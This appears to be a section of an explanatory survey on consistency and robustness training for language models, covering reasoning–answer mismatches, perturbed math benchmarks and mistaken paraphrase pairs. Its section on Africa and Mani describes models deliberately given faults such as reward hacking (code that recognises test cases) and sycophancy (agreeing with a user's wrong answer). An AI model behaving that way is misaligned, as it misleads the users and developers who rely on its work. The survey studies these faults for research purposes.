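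Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a similar split in models that reason before they answer. They asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, simple questions about pictures, and added misleading text, either a false caption or a false start to the model's chain of thought. Another model judged whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. Five open models trained with reinforcement learning often reached a wrong option in their reasoning and then gave the correct answer. The models that best withstood the misleading text had the most mismatches, even on questions without it.

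The researchers then trained a model with a reward that depended on the final answer and its format. In one version, 40% of the picture questions came with an added caption or opening, half of them correct and half misleading. After this training, the model was nearly as accurate with false captions as without them. But agreement between reasoning and answer tended to decline during training, with or without the added text.

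Rewarding an answer only when it was correct and matched the reasoning kept the two in agreement. But when this reward was combined with the added text, the model learned to follow the helpful captions and openings, which was an easy way to earn the reward, instead of learning to recognize the misleading ones. Results also varied between random seeds, sometimes more than between sets of training data.

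These mismatches between reasoning and answer were much less common in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two Gemini models, which also lost less accuracy when misled. Their training differed from that of the other models in many ways, so we cannot tell from this comparison what made the difference.

### Failing the same way every time

A model can also apply a wrong procedure consistently. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, tested this with isomorphic variants, versions of a problem that need the same calculation with different numbers. The correct answer changes with the numbers, so consistency here means solving all the variants of a problem or failing all of them.

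They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer with short programs, a format called program-of-thought. For the pencil problem, the program would multiply boxes by pencils per box and subtract the gift. These are the results for Llama on 1,121 GSM8K problems with about six variants each, where the training programs used typed variables instead of specific names and numbers:

| Measure | Before | After |
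|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original problems | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Gap | 14.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Original solved, at least one variant failed | 431 problems | 212 problems |
| Original failed, at least one variant solved | 167 problems | 87 problems |
| Original and all variants failed | about 17 problems | about 45 problems |

The last row can be calculated from the other figures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models "learn to fail the same way", and the rise from 17 to 45 supports this. But accuracy rose by about five points on both originals and variants, so the training also corrected many errors. The gap between originals and variants may be easier to close than it looks, because many failures involve rounding. When the program's result is rounded automatically, accuracy on the variants rises from 76.0% to 83.1%, and the gap to the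 same original scores narrows from 7.6 to 5.2 points.

The gains were limited to the format and dataset used for training. When the fine-tuned Llama wrote an ordinary chain of thought instead of a program, it solved the original but failed a variant on 584 problems, compared with 611 before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on MATH variants fell from 61.6% to 59.9%.

*Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (2026) describes a similar risk in its own method, which makes a model less sensitive to paraphrases without retraining it. If the model makes systematic errors, the method may make them more repeatable instead of correcting them.

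### Ignoring a change that matters

In the examples so far, the model fails to apply the right reasoning to a problem it has read correctly. It can also become so stable that it misses a change in the problem. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between these two kinds of error. A model is excessively sensitive when it changes its answer although the correct answer stays the same, and excessively invariant when it keeps its answer although the correct one changes.

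If a perturbation budget counts changed words, it may be impossible to include the edits that preserve the answer without also including some that change it. Replacing 8 pencils with 9 changes one word, while a paraphrase of the whole problem may change twenty. A budget of twenty words includes both edits, so training would teach the model to answer 38 when the answer is 44. A budget below one word excludes the 9, but it also excludes the paraphrase, so the model could still fail on it.

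A better distance measure would place every input that shares a given input's answer closer to it than any input with a different answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the task, because a program with one labelled example of each class could then classify any new input correctly by finding the nearest example.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong, as researchers showed with handwritten digits. One of them edited 50 images by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people read 88% of the edited images as a different digit. The researchers then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under changes of that size. It agreed with the human readers on only 12% of the edited images. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original digit is still correct even when people now see another one.

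Adversarial training also made networks less responsive to real changes. When edits of up to 0.3 per pixel changed the digit that people saw, an ordinary network's label matched theirs 33% of the time, and the label from a network trained against edits of that size never did. Even networks trained against edits smaller than 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

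Methods that train on pairs of prompts do not need a distance, so they can avoid this trade-off, but only if someone has paired the prompts correctly. Suppose a box contains eight pencils, one of each whole-centimetre length from 1 to 8. Three are at least 6 centimetres long, and six are at most 6 centimetres long. A paraphrasing program takes the question "How many pencils are at least 6 centimetres long?" and replaces "at least" with "at most", and the developer accepts the two questions as equivalent.

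Before training, the model answers 3 to the first question with probability 0.9 and 6 to the second with probability 0.8, with the rest of the probability on the other number. As in bias-augmented consistency training, the developer uses the model's response to the first question as the target for the second. With a learning rate of 1, the first step on average adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to the score of 3 and subtracts 0.7 from the score of 6:

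| Training steps | Probability of 3 for "at most" (wrong) | Probability of 6 for "at most" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

With further steps, the probability of the wrong answer approaches 0.9. A test that contained the same mistaken pair would count this as better consistency. Accuracy on the original question would not show the error either, because the model's answer to that question has not changed.

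### When the old method no longer works

Even without consistency training, a model can make this kind of mistake because the changed problem resembles a familiar one. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edits 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection in two ways. A simple edit changes the answer but keeps the method of solution, while a hard edit makes that method fail. Both edits change as little text as possible, and a second annotator checked every new answer.

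| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The hard edits usually require harder mathematics, so the drops in accuracy do not show how often a model overlooked the change. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorization, which includes keeping the old assumptions and applying the old method without checking that it still fits.

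In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 trios and 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which allows only 2 of the 6 possible orders for each consecutive trio, so the answer is 1/36. Claude sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

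Showing models the original problem and its solution helped them with some hard edits and misled them on others, so most models gained less than 5 points overall. Huang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would do similar harm, but they did not test this.

Other researchers have found the same problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when problems redefined a familiar rule. The model used the standard order of arithmetic operations even when told to use a new one. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a model that correctly derived −1 for a rewritten problem, then reasoned its way to 20, the answer to the original. In *NumPert* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-32B judged 81.7% of true claims correctly, but only 23.5% after the most harmful of six kinds of numerical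 edit had made them false.

Most of these figures come from old models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, which ranked models on 500 unmodified MATH problems, stopped adding new models because the scores had saturated. *ReverseMath* found that models returned to the original answer less often on newer benchmarks, which fits the idea that they had memorized some of the older benchmarks. Training for robustness does not have to make a model ignore changes. For example, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-Perturb rose after Seirênes training.

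### Reinforcing a fault the model already has

Consistency training often uses a model's own responses as targets, so it could preserve whatever is wrong with them. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to have a known fault, applied seven consistency methods, and measured how common the fault was afterwards.

The researchers induced four faults. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. Spurious correlation means relying on a misleading clue, such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review. Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

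The last two columns of the table show the average change from activation consistency training and bias-augmented consistency training, the two methods that use a clean prompt to correct the response to a disturbed one:

| Fault | Runs of all methods in which it became rarer | Activation method | Bias-augmented method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
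| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani argue that consistency training removes behaviour that varies under perturbation and strengthens behaviour that does not. Suppose a model is trained on the majority vote of five independent responses. If it hacks the test in 30% of its responses, hacking wins the vote 16% of the time. If it agrees with a mistaken user in 70% of responses, agreement wins 84% of the time. Training on the winners would make the hacking rarer and the agreement more common.

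As evidence, the researchers compared training responses from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model. The two models' responses diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the hacks took many forms. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model's responses under different perturbations.

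In their control experiments, fine-tuning a model on one of its own responses to each prompt, with no comparison or selection, also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points on average, but barely changed sycophancy. Some of the improvement therefore comes from training on self-generated text, while the rise in sycophancy seems to require selecting or revising the responses. Selecting responses with a separate reward model also reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy, so the pattern is not unique to consistency methods.

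The sycophancy result seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who used the same two clean-prompt methods to make models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues' models usually responded well to clean prompts, whereas the models deliberately made sycophantic were often sycophantic even on clean prompts. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Africa and Mani's example of a clean prompt, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer the model could agree with.

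Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models, which had no instruction tuning, but reduced it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Developers who apply consistency training after instruction tuning may avoid the problem, although Africa and Mani recommend testing for it.

The faults were also artificial, and naturally occurring ones may respond differently. Language models judged many of the responses, so judging errors may affect the results. Each experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model ran only once, and the study did not test deliberate deception. As a side effect, the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in almost every run measured, whatever the fault.

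### What the training set needs

A training set for consistency needs verified answers, and it needs pairs that should differ as well as pairs that should agree:

| Second prompt in the pair | Correct answers | What training should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid instead of Maya | 38 and 38 | Match the responses |
| An added sentence about short pencils | 38 and 38 | Match the responses |
| 9 pencils per box instead of 8 | 38 and 44 | Keep the answers apart |
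| "At most" instead of "at least" | 3 and 6 | Keep the answers apart |

If $y$ and $y'$ are the verified answers to $x$ and $x'$, a loss that follows this table is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\mathrm{CE}(x',y')+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[y=y']\,D\big(r(x),r(x')\big).$$

The bracket switches off the consistency loss when the answers differ. Without it, the verified answers would not protect the model from a mistaken pair. In the pencil-length example, if training gives equal weight to the correct answer, 6, and the mistaken target from the "at least" question, the probability of 6 settles at 0.55. That is better than 0.10 but still below the 0.80 before training. Two prompts can also share an answer but require different reasoning, so equal answers do not always justify matching whole responses.

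Verification is hard to automate. A program labelled the isomorphic variants, and about 8% of its answers for GSM8K and 17% for MATH were wrong. A correct answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues' experiments show, so the reasoning needs its own check.

Outside arithmetic, people may disagree about which pairs of prompts should get different responses. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled a pair "invariant" if race or gender should make no difference to the response, "dependent" if a good response has to take it into account, and "agnostic" if either approach is reasonable. A person's gender shouldn't affect advice on resetting a password, but it may affect advice on cancer screening.

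Demir and colleagues train the model to give similar treatment only on invariant pairs. For each pair, they swap words such as "she" and "he" so that a reward model can score both sets of responses under the same prompt, and then compare the sets' quality. In open-ended answers, this worked better than matching the probabilities of individual tokens, which produced responses that began alike and then diverged. When the training data also included the other kinds of pair, the quality of responses to dependent pairs was maintained. But every version only slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that their labels depend on contestable judgments about when race or gender should matter.

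A test set also needs both pairs where the answer should stay the same and pairs where it should change, because a model that gives the same answer to everything has a flip rate of zero. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore uses separate scores. One measures how much paraphrasing a caption changes the model's rating of how well it fits an image. Another measures how often the model rates the true caption above one with a wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same rating would get a perfect first score and a second score of zero.
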